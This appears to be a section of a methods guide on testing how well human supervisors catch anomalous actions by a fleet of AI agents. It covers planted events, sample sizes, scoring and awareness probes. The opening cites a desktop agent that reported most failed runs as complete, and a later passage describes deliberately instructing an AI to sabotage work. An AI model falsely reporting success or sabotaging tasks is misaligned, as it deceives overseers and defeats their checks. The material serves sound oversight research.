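Counting the real anomalies that supervisors find doesn't give the miss rate, because nobody has counted the ones they missed. Suppose supervisors find 20 harmful actions in a month. Their hit rate is 91% if the agents took 22 such actions, but 42% if they took 48. The agents are unlikely to report the missed ones themselves. *CURA* (2026) reports that 64 of 71 failed runs by a desktop agent ended with a claim that the task was complete, and none with an admission of failure.

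### How to run the test

For the shop, a planted-event test could go like this:

1. **Write the anomalies.** The set should include single actions (an unrelated deletion), whole runs (a report of tests that the agent never ran) and groups (a dozen agents copying the same wrong setting). A second person should confirm that each one is clearly an anomaly.
2. **Insert them into recorded or live logs** at a rate close to the real one.
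3. **Keep the reviewers blind.** They should know that the team plants events, but not when, how many or which kinds. Somebody outside the review team keeps the list.
4. **Record every response**, including flags on normal records, the time each response took, and what the reviewer did next.
5. **Repeat the test with the old display** on the same traffic.

If the team inserts events directly into the alert list, the test covers only the supervisor. If the team inserts them into the raw log, the test also covers whether the software marks them, so the result is the share of anomalies that the supervisor and the software catch together.

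*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a more demanding version, in which researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage work and then count how many of its subversive actions the organisation detects. The resulting logs are more natural than those a person could write by hand. However, the test requires a sealed-off copy of the working environment, and the paper rates the method's feasibility as low to moderate.

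A comparison of two displays has to allow for learning. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. If the shop tested everyone on the old display first, the new one could seem 23 percentage points better even if it didn't help. So half of the reviewers should start with the old display and half with the new one. Nobody should see the same planted event twice, so the team needs two sets of events, and each set should appear equally often on each display.

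The events also need to vary. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, a difference that hadn't appeared in the pilot. If a test uses only three or four different events, its results may depend more on which events were chosen than on the display.

### Scoring the result

To calculate d′, the team also needs a false alarm rate, and for that it needs records it knows are normal. Two people could read a sample of recorded sessions in full and remove anything doubtful. The reviewers in the test would then see the remaining sessions mixed with the planted ones. The table shows two possible outcomes for a new display, with 82 planted events and 1,000 normal records for each display.

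| Display | Planted events caught | Normal records flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 49 (60%) | 40 (4%) | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| New, outcome A | 66 (80%) | 40 (4%) | 2.6 | 0.45 |
| New, outcome B | 66 (80%) | 120 (12%) | 2.0 | 0.16 |

Outcome A is a gain in sensitivity, but Outcome B is only a shift in the criterion, which the shop might have achieved by asking people to flag more.

A missed event has no detection time, so average detection time covers only the events that people caught. A display on which they miss all the difficult events will therefore look fast. A better measure is the share of events caught before the harm would have become hard to undo, with misses counted as failures.

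A test is more useful if it also records the stage at which each miss occurred. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants made at least one extra check in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, but those checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. (They fixed two more defects in other ways.) For the shop, the equivalent record would show whether the software marked the event and whether the supervisor opened the log, understood it and took the right action. If most misses occur after the supervisor has opened the log, a brighter colour on the tile won't prevent them.

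### Keeping planted events realistic and harmless

Airports have the most experience of testing people with planted events. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The planted threats were a useful measure, because screeners who caught more of them were also more likely to catch the real items. But screeners caught an average of 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted threats. A supervisor who catches 90% of planted events will therefore probably catch fewer than 90% of real anomalies.

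Unrealistic events may explain part of the difference. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and about a third had visible flaws or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. A command planted in an agent's activity might stand out because it has the wrong file path or because the agent's next steps don't react to it. Before the test, the team can ask a few people who won't take part to separate planted events from real ones. If they do better than chance, the planted events need to be more realistic.

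Planted actions do no harm if they appear on the display but no agent carries them out. If the test needs an agent that really misbehaves, the agent should work in a sandbox with invented customers and passwords that don't work on any real system. The software should leave planted actions out of the baselines and control charts, or they will gradually change what counts as normal.

After finding a planted event, the shop's supervisor should recheck the real log, which may still contain a genuine problem. Airport screeners had to do the same, inspecting the bag again without the planted image. Skipping this check is less dangerous than assuming a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted threat, which Buser and colleagues warn screeners may do. When a supervisor flags something real, the display should show that it was not a test and keep the case open until somebody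 has investigated it.

Planted events also take time away from real ones. Five planted alerts a day, at 3 minutes each, would use 15 minutes of the two hours the shop can spare for alerts. The software should stop planting events during a real incident or when the queue is full. The results will then cover only quieter periods, so the team should test busy periods with recorded traffic.

### How many planted events are enough

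The number of events depends mostly on how small a difference the team wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the hit rates with the two displays and p̄ is their average, the usual formula for the number of events per display is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For hit rates of 60% and 80%, the formula gives

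n = (1.270 + 0.532)² / 0.2² = 81.2

which rounds up to 82. The last column shows how long the same number of natural anomalies would take to occur in the shop, at 2.4 a shift.

| Hit rates to tell apart | Events per display | Shifts per display, natural events only |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 | 13 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 | 34 |
| 80% and 90% | 199 | 83 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | 148 |

Even after 34 shifts with each display, the shop would still not know how many natural anomalies everyone had missed.

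The formula assumes independent responses, but one reviewer's responses are correlated because some reviewers are better than others. Suppose different people test each display, each person sees 20 planted events, and the correlation between one person's responses is 0.05. The required number of events then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 160 per display, which takes eight reviewers instead of four. Having every reviewer use both displays removes most of this problem.

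Comparing individual reviewers takes more data than comparing displays. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the people tested. Buser and colleagues found that reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took about 100 planted threats per screener. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728, depending on the period. At five planted events a day, the shop would need 20 working days to reach 100, so it should be slow to penalise a supervisor for one bad week.

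Screeners' hit rates rose over the four years, and as more screeners approached a perfect score, the same number of planted threats distinguished less well between them. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest threats when the average hit rate nears 90%. If the shop does this, it should keep some events unchanged, because otherwise a falling hit rate could just mean the new events are harder.

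### What a perfect score proves

Catching every planted event doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent events is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, m is approximately 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A supervisor who catches all of 30 planted events could still have a miss rate of up to about 10%, and one who catches all of 82 could have a miss rate of up to 3.7%. Showing that supervisors miss fewer than 1% would take about 300 events without a single miss. (The approximation is too pessimistic for very small tests. With five events, the exact limit is 45%, not 60%.)

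The limit applies only to events like the planted ones. If the 82 events are split evenly among single actions, whole runs and groups of agents, each kind has about 27. Even if all of them are caught, the miss rate for each kind could still be as high as 11%.

### More events or realistic rarity

Planting many events each day is the quickest way to get enough of them, but people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The table shows this trade-off for a supervisor who reviews 50 whole-shift records a day, 2.4 of which contain a natural anomaly. Each planted event adds one record to the 50. The miss rates come from the same rough extrapolation as before.

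| Planted records a day | Working days to reach 82 | Share of records with an anomaly | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 21% |
| 1 | 82 | 7% | 19% |
| 5 | 17 | 13% | 15% |
| 20 | 5 | 32% | 10% |

A test with 20 planted records a day would finish within a week, but the measured miss rate would be about half the real one. Frequent events may also keep people more alert than normal work does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence.

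The team can keep events rare by running the test for longer or using more reviewers. If ten people each review traffic with one planted record a day, together they will have seen 82 planted records by the end of the ninth day. If they all review the same recorded traffic, the test will contain only nine different anomalies, which is risky when some are much harder to notice than others. Giving each reviewer different events avoids this.

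Another option is to test at two levels, such as one and 20 planted records a day. If the hit rate is clearly lower at one a day, the result at 20 a day overstates how well the display works, and the team should expect real performance to be nearer the lower figure, or below it. But with 82 events at each level, the test will reliably detect only a large drop, such as from 80% to 60%.

Raised prevalence is less of a problem when comparing two displays, because it affects both. It can still hide a difference by pushing both hit rates towards 100%. Distinguishing a 90% hit rate from a 95% one would take 435 events per display. If the shop plans to keep planting five records a day permanently to reduce misses, five a day is the right level for the test, because it will also be the level in normal work.

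### Freezing the screen and asking questions

A planted-event test shows whether people caught an anomaly, but it may not show whether they understood what the fleet was doing. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests this directly. The experimenter stops a simulation at an unexpected moment, hides the displays and asks questions with answers that the simulation's records can confirm. The questions cover what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For the shop, they might be:

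- Which agents can write to customer records at the moment?
- Which agent is doing something unrelated to its task?
- Which agent will need an answer next?

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of reviews, reports that SAGAT detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies. The rate was 94% among the 64 studies that used the method as intended. These rates are high, but studies that found no difference may have been less likely to be published.

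Pausing the work to ask questions takes time. In *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training*, three pauses with 17 questions lengthened an 8-minute medical scenario to 14 minutes. Pausing is also hard in live work, because the agents carry on while the supervisor answers. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military exercise in which questions appeared on participants' screens twice a day. Questions on that schedule are easier to fit into the work, but the researchers needed to know about events in advance to write them.

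SAGAT hides the screen, so it tests what supervisors remember. A good display of 50 agents saves them from having to remember, so a supervisor who can find any agent's state in two seconds might still score badly. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks questions without stopping the work, and *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes it as designed for real-time research. If the display stays in view, the time supervisors take to answer shows how easily they can find the information. Either method can help explain a low hit rate, but good answers don't prove that supervisors catch anomalies.

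### Evaluations of agent oversight, and proposals to certify it

Several recent studies, including *Coding With "Enemy"* and Anthropic's test with dangerous permission prompts, have planted failures in agents' work. Most found that participants caught few of the failures, but each participant worked with one agent, not a fleet. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in its field. Fleet displays also seem to be proposed often but rarely evaluated.

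A test of the shop's display should also ask for an explicit decision on each reviewed record. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw an agent that came across manipulative web pages, and letting the playback continue counted as approval. A person who had stopped paying attention would therefore be counted the same way as one who agreed with the agent.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking the oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that the supervisor has had training. This is easy, but a supervisor could pass and still miss most anomalies. An empirical test would have supervisors monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect bad outputs and intervene correctly.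 It would need experts in user studies, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat it after changing the system or the staff.

They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives no clear answer. The shop could reasonably use a checklist every month and a planted-event test after any major change to the display, the model or the review team. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) also recommends including requests whose permission is ambiguous, and measuring decision time and workload alongside correct refusals. Ambiguous requests are closer to real work, but the team would have to score them separately because reviewers may reasonably disagree about them.

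### Signs that a display is failing in use

Between tests, ordinary records can reveal problems. None of these signs is conclusive, because most have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| People approve actions within seconds | The actions are trivial | Whether the fastest approvals include more missed planted events |
| People close alerts in bulk | One fault caused them all | A random few of the closed alerts |
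| People choose "always allow" | The actions are low-risk | Which dangerous actions the setting covers |
| Nobody opens the logs of unflagged agents | The sampling takes place elsewhere | When somebody last read each agent's log |
| Harm is complete before anyone responds | The action was too fast for any person | Whether a block should cover it |
| An agent continues after a refusal | Another person approved the action | Whether the stop control works |
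| Outsiders report incidents first | The harm appeared only outside the organisation | What the display showed at the time |

Review times are informative only when compared with the work being reviewed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect, so a minimum review time wouldn't necessarily prevent misses. Choosing "Always allow" can reflect a badly designed prompt as much as a careless user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to choose it.

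*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies real incidents, includes one in which an academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. Outside reports like this are the most useful sign on the list because they give a minimum for the miss rate. If the shop learns of ten incidents in a year and outsiders were the first to report three of them, its supervisors missed at least 30%. The true rate is higher if other incidents went unreported.
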